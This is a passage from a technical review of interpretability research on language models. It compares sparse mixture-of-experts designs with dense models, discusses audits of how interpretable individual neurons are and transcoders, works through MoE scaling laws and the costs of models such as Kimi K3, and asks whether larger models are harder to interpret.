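| Design | Compared with | Measure | Baseline | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoWE | Standard MoE | Loss (lower is better) | 2.22 | 2.417 |
| MoE-X, small | Standard MoE | Perplexity (lower is better) | 18.36 | 19.42 |
| Rank-1 experts, similarity routing | The same experts, standard router | Perplexity (lower is better) | 32.76 | 33.93 |
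| Monet, 4.1 billion parameters | Dense, 3.8 billion parameters | Average accuracy on eight tests | 52.0% | 51.1% |

MoWE loses the most performance. The standard MoE's loss was 0.232 below the dense model's and MoWE's was 0.035 below, so MoWE kept only 15 percent of the gain. Some of the difference comes from the standard MoE's larger size, since it has a third more parameters and uses 3 percent more compute. But MoWE's experts are also severely restricted, since each can only raise or lower one number, while a standard expert can move the residual stream in many directions.

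MoE-X does not restrict where its experts write, and its performance suffers much less. The small MoE-X improved on a dense model's loss by about three quarters as much as a standard MoE did, though the dense model had fewer active parameters than either. A medium-sized MoE-X did slightly better than the standard MoE on two sets of text and slightly worse on two others.

The better of Monet's two versions scored about one percentage point below a dense model of similar total size in accuracy, and the other scored nearly two points below. These are small models from 2025, trained on only 100 billion tokens, so the gap matters more than the scores.

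The figures for rank-1 experts come from a companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026). The similarity router gave worse predictions than the router it was compared with, mostly because it was smaller. When both routers had the same number of parameters, two thirds of the gap disappeared. Using tiny experts worsened predictions more. A dense model with the same total number of parameters reached a perplexity of 29.36, but its feed-forward layers used about 93 times as much compute per token. A dense model with equal compute reached 34.49, within the range of 33.93 to 34.72 across 15 runs with similarity routing. At this scale, then, the tiny experts predicted little or no better than a dense model with equal compute, even though the MoE stored many more weights.

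## Dense models read neuron by neuron

People who argue that sparsity makes networks easier to understand assume that dense networks are hard to understand. In late 2026, several researchers re-examined the neurons of ordinary language models and found them much easier to interpret than most of the field had believed. If they are right, there is less need for sparse designs to make networks interpretable.

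### From under 2 percent to 90 percent

The claim that attracted the most attention comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Nick Cammarata from October 2026. It describes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open dense model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. By this count, about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The model has about 3.3 million poles, so even the last group contains between 65,000 and 130,000.

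Earlier attempts produced far worse results. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, the median score was 0. The models, tools and standards have changed since then, so the rise to 90 percent doesn't measure how much clearer neurons have become.

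A judge reads the text on which a pole is active and decides how many different things it responds to. The answer depends partly on how many weak activations the judge includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Trump and weakly to MAGA hats, and another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines. Suppose a pole fires strongly on one token in 1,000. The top 1 percent of tokens will then include nine weak activations for every strong one, but a cutoff at half the maximum activation may exclude all the weak ones. Cammarata treats the 90 percent as a rough guide for this reason. Mistakes in judging can also make a neuron look worse than it is. The audit tool listed some unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text and didn't take into account that the next word was "boat".

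Judges also have to decide what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic, but its training history connects the three triggers. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most apparent polysemanticity. The account is convincing for this neuron, but a judge free to look for such links could find one between many pairs of triggers.

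The essay's evidence from image models is harder to attribute to lenient judging. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Neurons were also mostly easy to interpret in versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a neuron covered a broader concept, such as cars in general, instead of several unrelated ones. Under superposition, smaller models should have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts. But the result may not hold for language models, which have far more rare facts to store than image classifiers.

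### Why each neuron counts twice

The reason for counting poles separately lies in how modern neurons work. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, set it out for the gated neurons that most current language models use. ("MLP" is another name for a feed-forward layer.) Like the neurons inside MoE experts, each one multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, after passing the first through a function:

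a = σ(g) · u

With Swish or a similar function as σ, σ(g) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. If g is 5, the activation is about 20 when u is 4 and about −20 when u is −4. The neuron is therefore most positive on inputs that point along the sum of the weights for g and u, and most negative on inputs that point along the weights for g minus those for u. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so the inputs that make the neuron strongly positive may be unrelated to those that make it strongly negative.

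Counting poles separately is reasonable, but it makes the 90 percent a share of poles rather than of neurons. If one pole's clarity were independent of the other's, about 81 percent of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and therefore two functions in all.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Researchers can also judge a neuron by its effect. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so its negative pole adds the opposite of what its positive pole adds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) put these outputs into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain that the lens measures how small changes at one layer affect what comes later and averages the result over many positions in text. They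 add that very noisy measurements at some positions can corrupt the average.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" when a prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by its triggers, but its output has one clear meaning.

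In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The 1 percent is a share of cases, not of neurons, and it covers only concepts added at the same moment, so a neuron that helps with two unrelated facts by adding the same word would not affect it. That makes sense for predicting the next word, but someone who wants to know why the model is about to write "John" can't tell from this neuron whether the topic is hacking or the Bible. They have to trace what made it fire.

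### Fifty neurons in place of a layer

If neurons are easy to interpret, researchers may not need to train a second network to interpret them. A transcoder is one such network. It learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a dense layer's own strongest neurons could be used instead of a transcoder's features.

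Shabalin and Piotrowski worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 20,480 poles in each layer. On each token, they kept roughly the 50 strongest activations and set the rest to zero. On its own, this pruning gave a result further from the layer's true output than a constant average would have been. They then trained a single matrix of weights to correct the pruned output. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce doesn't affect the model's behavior. However, they trained the correction partly to keep the predictions close, which gave it an advantage over any transcoder trained only to copy the layer, so the result doesn't show that 50 neurons are enough by themselves.

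They also compared the features of 13 published transcoders with the neurons of the dense models they came from. They called a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of a single neuron. There were hardly any neuron features in early layers, but in late layers they accounted for over half of all feature activations. Among the Gemma models, their share of late-layer activations rose from 57.9 percent at 1 billion parameters to 82.8 percent at 27 billion.

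Neuron features also reappear more reliably. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer, changing only the random starting weights, and counted the features that turned up in both:

| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Even in a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, which is close to the number of poles in the layer. Most of the others may be accidents of training. But at the largest size, slightly more than half of the stable features matched no single neuron, so transcoders also reliably find features that don't correspond to individual neurons.

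### Minor jobs and weak activations

A neuron that responds most strongly to one thing can still affect the model through its weaker responses to others. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they used only the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when they sampled the whole range. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in one layer and none dedicated to red. The transcoder's features, which each combine two to four neurons, do isolate "red".

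*NeuronScope* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In three open models, descriptions that split a neuron's triggers into separate patterns predicted its activations better than descriptions from earlier methods did. The method also revises its descriptions repeatedly, which may account for part of the gain.

These weaker activations would matter little if removing them barely raised a model's loss. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. But that model is a mixture of experts. A reply on LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the increase in loss within 2.9 percent. The largest dense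 Gemma 3 model needs 21.5 percent of its neurons, or about 286,000 per token, and the smallest needs 37.9 percent.

Dense models thus seem to depend much more on weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in their model have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3 percent of their range. If only those 6 percent of activations were clear in the largest Gemma 3 model, more than two thirds of the activations it needs would be unclear.

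A neuron's role can also be important even if removing it barely changes the average loss. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and describe one for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. If a neuron's second role affects one token in a million, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. Yet whether the model refuses a dangerous request might depend on that token.

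### From clear neurons to circuits

Some circuits are easy to find in dense neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite work that traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. When they switched off the transcoder features that match these neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

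Facts are spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. A circuit like this may be too large to follow even if each part is readable.

Dense models are also hard to read because their neurons have so many connections. The strength of the link between two neurons depends on how closely the direction one writes matches the directions the other reads. In a dense model these are almost never exactly at right angles, so nearly every neuron has some link to every neuron in later layers. Two neighboring layers of 10,240 neurons each have about 105 million such links between them, whereas the units in Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues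 that models compress features in the residual stream rather than in MLP neurons, because the need is much greater there and compressing them everywhere would create too much interference. Clear neurons would remove one reason for making weights sparse, but sparse models would still have fewer connections to trace.

### One job per neuron, or one neuron per concept

These results can be consistent with those of Herbst and colleagues, whose probes found dense neurons more mixed than expert neurons, because the two methods measure different things. The probes test whether a concept has its own neuron, while Cammarata's audit checks whether a neuron has a single role. Suppose ten neurons each respond to a different tenth of all nouns. Each has a clear role, but a probe that uses only one of them finds 10 percent of nouns and gets an F1 of 0.18, even with no false positives.

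Dense models may also have too few neurons for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units whose strongest activation fell on a particular two-word phrase. Of 1,500 phrases, 75.6 percent had such a unit among transcoder features, 20.1 percent among neurons in a Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model, and almost none among dense neurons. But expert neurons seem clear partly because the router sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead. The low scores of dense neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' small story models are also compatible with Cammarata's view, since smaller networks should have broader neurons.

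### How much a description explains

Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons predict their behavior. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. But if a neuron fires in 1 percent of passages and the model is wrong equally often on both kinds, only about 16 percent of the passages it picks out would activate the neuron. In a harder test, the model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off that the method could at best repair.

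Some researchers doubt that this amounts to understanding. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because someone could know when most neurons fire and still understand very little about how they produce an answer together.

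Even incomplete descriptions can be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons in open models, chosen by their descriptions and outputs, detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons chosen this way also steered models about as well as trained methods did. These uses depend on the descriptions being accurate on unfamiliar text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes testing them on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

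## How sparsity made trillion-parameter models affordable

The largest open language models are mixtures of experts, mainly because of cost. These models run only a few experts on each token, so developers can add more experts at little extra cost, and have built models with trillions of parameters this way. The worry that sparsity will leave more of a model unexplained depends on how sparse developers can make their models.

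### Six operations per active parameter

During training, each parameter that a token uses takes part in about six arithmetic operations. Making the prediction takes a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to improve the parameter takes about four more operations. The total for a training run is therefore roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, checked the formula for MoE models against a more detailed count that included attention. The two were close at every level of sparsity, and closer still for larger models. (They used texts of 2,048 tokens. In much longer texts, attention spends more effort comparing tokens with one another, which the formula leaves out.)

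In the original mixture-of-experts design from 1991, every expert usually ran on every input, so adding experts added computation. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, credits Shazeer and colleagues with separating model size from computation by running only the few highest-scoring experts for each input.

The saving is large in practice. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, which trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives its approximate training compute, along with that of two dense models trained on the same number of tokens:

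| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Dense, same active size | 32 billion | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Dense, same total size | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |

A dense model with a trillion parameters would need 31 times as much compute as K2. With K2's compute, it could train on only about 500 billion tokens, or half a token per parameter. A common rule of thumb for dense models is about 20 tokens per parameter.

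### Lower loss for the same compute

Extra parameters are worth storing only if they improve the model. To find out when they do, Abnar and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained models that ran between 2 and 100 percent of their experts. They looked for the best model size at each level of sparsity, using compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations.

At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense models but fewer active ones. Having fewer active parameters reduces the computation per token, so the model can train on more text within the same budget, while the additional total parameters give it more room to store what it learns. Researchers interpreting the best sparse model therefore have less computation to trace on any one token but more parameters to explain altogether.

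The result changes if the total size is fixed too. Models with fewer than about 500 million parameters usually did best with no sparsity, because making a small model sparse leaves too little of it active. As the fixed size grew, the best models ran a smaller share of their experts, because a large dense model would use up the budget before it had been trained on enough text.

Abnar and colleagues summarized their results in a formula for the loss:

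L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/p^λ + d/(p^δ · N^γ) + e

Here N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and p is the share of experts that run. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the model gets larger and is trained on more text. The third depends only on sparsity, and its fitted exponent λ is negative (−0.17), so it falls as fewer experts run. The fourth depends roughly on p · N, because δ and γ are both about 0.16. That product is roughly the number of active parameters, so the term rises when fewer parameters are active. The constant e remains however large the model and its training set become.

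For example, a budget of 10²¹ operations could train a dense model with 3 billion parameters on 56 billion tokens, or an MoE with 10 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens. This assumes, for simplicity, that all the MoE's parameters belong to experts and that a tenth of the experts run, so 1 billion parameters are active.

| Term | Depends on | Dense | MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/N^α | Total parameters | 0.04 | 0.02 |
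| b/D^β | Training tokens | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| c/p^λ | Share of experts running | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| d/(p^δ · N^γ) | Roughly, active parameters | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| e | Nothing | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Predicted loss | | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The MoE loses about 0.10 by having fewer active parameters, but gains more than that from the additional text and from the sparsity term.

The formula explained 99 percent of the variation in loss among the models used to fit it, but only 68 percent among the sparsest models, which Abnar and colleagues had held back to test it. It is therefore less reliable at the sparsity levels the largest models now use.

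Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a similar formula at Amazon, using about 150 training runs and models with up to 79 billion parameters. They define p as the share of active parameters and divide the fourth term by G^0.95, where G is the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. Doubling G nearly halves that term, so the formula favors small experts. In the runs, however, the benefit leveled off or slightly reversed between G = 4 and G = 8.

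Sarkar and colleagues' value of λ is positive, so the third term rises with sparsity instead of falling. But they report that their data do not determine λ and most of the other constants separately, because a change in one can offset a change in another. The individual terms are therefore a poor guide to why sparsity helps, even when the whole formula predicts the loss well.

The two studies agree on the main question. With compute fixed, Sarkar and colleagues predicted that loss would keep falling as the share of active parameters shrank to 1.5 percent, the limit of their data. They expect it to stop falling eventually, because the penalties for sparsity in their formula come to outweigh the gains.

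### Inside Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released a much larger successor to K2 in July 2026. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the new model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. It needs about as much compute per token as a dense model one twenty-seventh its size.

*GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how one of K3's MoE layers processes a token. The token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router scores 896 experts and picks 16. A grid of weights shared by all these experts compresses the list to 3,584 numbers, and each chosen expert processes the compressed list with its own 3,072 neurons. The layer then adds up the weighted outputs, rescales the sum to a standard size, and uses another shared grid to expand it back to 7,168 numbers. Two other experts skip the compression and run on every token.

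The compression roughly halves the size of each expert. *LatentMoE* (2026), which introduced this kind of design, explains that a model can then have more experts, and run more of them on each token, with the same computing resources. For K3, 16 compressed experts use about as much computation as eight full-width ones.

These dimensions also show where the parameters are. Each of the 896 experts has three grids of 3,584 × 3,072 weights, or about 33 million weights in all. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 93 layers, one of them dense, which leaves 92 MoE layers. Li gives a simple approximation for the number of active parameters, which works well here:

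active ≈ always used + (experts chosen / all experts) × parameters in those experts

| Part of K3 | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Experts that the router chooses from | 2,723 billion | 49 billion |
| Experts that always run | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Attention and everything else | about 43 billion | about 43 billion |

About 97 percent of K3's parameters belong to experts that the router can skip, but these experts supply less than half of the parameters active on a token. K3 therefore uses 3.7 percent of its parameters for each token, although it runs only 1.8 percent of its experts.

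By the second measure, K3 is slightly less sparse than K2, which uses about 3.2 percent. *Kimi K3* reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, but attributes this to changes in attention, training and data as well as to the new expert design, so the contribution of sparsity alone is unknown.

### Counting what there is to explain

To describe every expert in K3, a researcher would have to cover 896 skippable experts in each MoE layer, or 82,432 in total, plus the 184 that always run. OLMoE, by comparison, has 1,024 experts. At 45 features per expert, the number Lasy and colleagues used, K3 would require about 3.7 million descriptions. Its skippable experts contain about 253 million neurons, about 4.5 million of which are in the experts that run on any one token.

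The number of ways to choose 16 experts from 896 is far larger:

896! / (16! × 880!) ≈ 7 × 10³³

This is the number of different sets of experts that could run in a single layer. K2 runs a similar share of its experts, eight of 384, but has only about 10¹⁶ possible sets per layer.

Someone who understood the 896 experts, the router and the shared grids could work out what any of the 7 × 10³³ possible sets of experts would do, because an expert gives the same output for a given token whichever other experts run, and the layer adds the weighted outputs together. Nearly all of these sets will never occur. Even if each of K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens had used a different set, they would have covered fewer than one in 10²⁰ of the sets possible in a K3 layer.

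Combinations of experts may still matter somewhat. K3 rescales the sum of the experts' outputs, so the strength of one expert's contribution depends on the others. The next layer receives only the sum, so it can respond to two experts together in a way it would not respond to either alone. *LatentMoE* attributes part of its accuracy gain to the greater variety of possible combinations. If that is right, some of what K3 has learned may lie in how its experts combine, and labels for single experts would miss it.

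### Why scattered zeros are slow

Weight sparsity also removes most of a network's multiplications in principle, but it doesn't reduce the cost of running the network in the same way. This is because GPUs get most of their speed from tensor cores, units that multiply small rectangular blocks of numbers called tiles. Moving numbers from memory is slow, and working in tiles lets the chip use each number several times once it has been loaded. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the tensor cores can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The general-purpose cores, which can work on individual numbers, can perform only about 60 trillion.

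Suppose one weight in a thousand is nonzero, scattered at random, and the chip works in tiles of 16 × 16. About 77 percent of the tiles contain only zeros, so the chip could skip them. Most of the others contain a single nonzero weight, but the tensor cores have to process all 256 entries, so they do more than 200 multiplications for every useful one. With tiles of 64 × 64, the chip could skip only 2 percent.

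The general-purpose cores can skip these wasted multiplications, but they are about 16 times slower. The chip also has to store the position of every nonzero weight and collect inputs from scattered places in memory. Even at peak speed, about 94 percent of a layer's weights would have to be zero for it to run as fast as a dense layer of the same shape.

The sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained are well beyond that point. However, a dense model with the same ability is much smaller, so running faster than a dense model of the same shape would not make the sparse models economical. Training is even harder to speed up, because the optimizer currently updates every weight, and Gao and colleagues would have to make those updates sparse too.

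An MoE avoids the problem because its unused weights come in whole blocks. The GPU skips the experts that the router leaves out and multiplies the grids of the chosen experts as it would those of any dense layer. Expert sparsity therefore takes much less compute to scale than the kind of sparsity that has produced the smallest known circuits, which needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a comparable dense model. However, the weights inside each expert are still densely connected.

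Gao and colleagues suggest building MoE models whose experts have sparse weights. They expect that such a model could have more nonzero weights without returning to superposition, because it would use only some of them on each token. The zeros inside each expert would still be scattered, though, so hardware would still process them inefficiently.

### Communication and memory

Abnar and colleagues counted only arithmetic, which understates the resources that sparse models need. Large MoE models spread their experts over many GPUs. In every MoE layer, the system must send each token's numbers to the GPUs that hold its experts and then collect the results. If one expert receives far more tokens than the rest, the other GPUs have to wait for it. Kimi (2026), which announced K3, identifies routing as one of the main difficulties at this level of sparsity and describes a new method for distributing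 tokens evenly among the experts.

Sarkar and colleagues timed the individual steps on GPUs and used the results to estimate how long different models would take to train. On 512 GPUs, the sparsest design they considered took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one. In a separate comparison at fixed sparsity, the design with the smallest experts took 2.66 times as long as the one with the largest.

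They then looked for the lowest loss within a fixed amount of GPU time, instead of a fixed number of operations. The best designs kept between 3.7 and 8.5 percent of their parameters active, and larger budgets did not consistently favor sparser models. K3, at 3.7 percent, is at the sparse end of this range. But many of these designs are well outside the range of the runs used to fit the loss formula. For a budget of 256 GPUs for 20 days, the best design used about 150 times as much compute as the largest of those runs.

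Four real training runs, of models with up to 250 billion parameters, support the general point. The model with the fewest active parameters, 5.6 billion, had the lowest loss for much of training when Sarkar and colleagues compared the models at equal numbers of operations. At equal hardware time, a model with 8.5 billion active parameters overtook it much earlier because it used the GPUs more efficiently.

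Sparsity also gives each expert fewer tokens to process at a time. On average, a K3 expert processes one token in 56. If a system is writing replies in 56 conversations at once, an expert gets about one token per step, and a GPU has to load the expert's 33 million weights to process that one token. Li lists loading weights among the new bottlenecks in very sparse models.

All the experts have to be in memory, too, even though most are idle. K3 stores its weights as 4-bit numbers, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. The weights alone would fill eight of the GPUs Sarkar and colleagues used, each with 179 gigabytes of usable memory. The 104 billion parameters active on one token would easily fit on a single GPU. Kimi recommends running the model on at least 64 chips, to benefit from fast connections among them.

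### Tasks that may need more active compute

A sparse model with a lower loss may still be worse at some tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse and dense models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but the sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, which involves answering questions about a passage. They suspect that this kind of task depends more on how much computation a model performs per token than on how much it has stored. They also cite work by Jelassi and colleagues in which adding experts kept improving memorization while reasoning stopped improving.

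A model can make up for some of this by writing more before it answers, since each additional token adds computation. Abnar and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems with one MoE and dense models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models worked examples of different lengths to vary how long their solutions were. Accuracy rose with solution length for every model, and it rose faster for the MoE than they would have expected for a dense model with as many active parameters.

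That comparison includes only one MoE, which had more total parameters than a dense model of the same active size. Still, it suggests that weaker reasoning need not stop developers from making models sparser. According to Hugging Face, K3, for example, always writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Overfitting to repeated text

The scaling formulas assume that developers can always find more text. As new text runs short, developers increasingly train on the same text several times. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that this repetition harms MoE models more than dense ones. They trained models with between 80 million and 1 billion active parameters. For each size, they kept the total number of training tokens fixed and repeated smaller and smaller collections of text to reach it.

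Dense models with 80 million parameters could be trained on the same text eight times with little harm. MoE models with the same number of active parameters were already getting worse at four repetitions. They still outperformed the dense models up to 16 repetitions but performed worse at 32. The pattern was much the same for web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles.

The total number of parameters seems to determine how severe the problem is. A dense model with 200 million parameters was affected more than an MoE with 158 million total parameters and less than one with 244 million, though both MoEs had only 80 million active. The stored parameters that lower the loss on fresh text evidently also give a model more room to memorize repeated text.

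Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the damage. With enough dropout, MoE models did better than dense ones even when the text was repeated more than 64 times, although no technique worked as well as fresh text.

Jha and colleagues trace part of the problem to the router, whose choices stabilize early in training. In a model that runs four of its 64 experts, an average expert then processes the same sixteenth of the text repeatedly. Models with more specialized experts also overfitted more. They suggest looking for training methods that limit this specialization, but such methods could make experts harder to describe.

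## Whether larger models are easier or harder to interpret

In 2019, Chris Olah, who then led the interpretability team at OpenAI, suggested that as models get stronger, they become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. Hubinger (2019) described this curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to interpret. A linear regression, for example, is a list of coefficients, one for each input. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret. Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and the curve rises. Beyond about human level, Olah expected it to fall again, because models would use concepts that are just as crisp but unfamiliar to people.

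This was a conjecture, and the post's only example of the rising part is that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. InceptionV1 is the better classifier but has far fewer parameters, so the example concerns ability rather than size. In the comments under Hubinger's post, Olah called the summary "pretty accurate" and added that people might still understand the unfamiliar concepts, but with more and more effort. Hubinger thought the final fall might disappear if AI systems helped with the interpreting. Daniel Filan later reviewed the post and found the evidence for the rise weak, because nobody had worked out how the classifiers computed their apparent concepts, and because a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find in a network. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty finding concepts in human brains.

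### Neurons that recur in different models

Recent measurements suggest that the curve rises for some neurons but not for others. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that appear in more than one model. They ran the same 10 million tokens through two separately trained models of similar size and compared the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. A match suggests that the neurons reflect something in the data rather than an accident of training.

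In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew as

matched neurons = c · N^α

where N is the number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The same was true of image models. Since α is below 1, larger models have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The clearest figures come from Pythia, a family of dense language models. The researchers compared two training runs at each size, and every run used the same amount of text:

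| Parameters | Neurons | Matched | Matched share | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 17% | 2,555 |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 13% | 5,366 |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12% | 10,753 |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 9% | 33,708 |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5% | 93,126 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of matched neurons grew tenfold, while the number of unmatched ones grew 36-fold. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

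The matched neurons also became easier to interpret as models grew. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly a neuron's output favors a few words. This preference rose with model size for matched neurons but stayed near zero on average for the others. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of neurons that passed this test rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones.

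One matched neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters responds to JavaScript. Using its activations to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages gave an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript gave only 0.09, barely above the 0.06 expected from chance.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as the best use of a limited budget. They assume that the feature ranked r in importance has a value proportional to r^−β, with β above 1, and that a network's capacity for giving features their own neurons grows in proportion to N. Making a feature cleaner helps less and less as it becomes clean. The best allocation then gives feature r a ratio of signal to interference of

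s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff r₀ grows as N^(1/β). If β is 1.5, a network with eight times as many neurons isolates about four times as many features. The most important features become cleaner, but the share of neurons with a feature of their own halves. The model assumes from the start that features always outnumber neurons, so it can't be evidence for superposition.

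An unmatched neuron can also be clear. Two models might divide nouns among their neurons differently, so that every neuron has a clear role but no close counterpart in the other model. Cammarata found one main job for about 90 percent of poles in a model with 32 billion parameters, which would be hard to explain if nearly all unmatched neurons were mixed. The average score for unmatched neurons may also hide many clear ones, particularly those whose outputs matter only to later layers.

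The pattern may also depend on how a model is trained. DINOv3, a family of image models, showed no steady growth in matched neurons. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is a part of its training that pushes some internal representations to resemble those from earlier in the run.

### Models trained to use labelled concepts

Interpretability also improved with scale in models designed for it, at least by their designers' own measures. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe models from the company Guide Labs that express their final hidden state as a sum:

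hidden state = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

An automated system labelled the training text with about 33,000 concepts, and the model learns another set three times as large without labels. Because the last step is linear, the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

The researchers trained models over a thousandfold range of compute, then trained Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Models trained with more compute detected labelled concepts more accurately, kept labelled and unlabelled concepts more separate, relied less on the residual, and had concepts that promoted words closer to their labels. In Steerling-8B, concepts accounted for 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions, and a language model rated the match between labels and promoted words at 3.77 out of 5.

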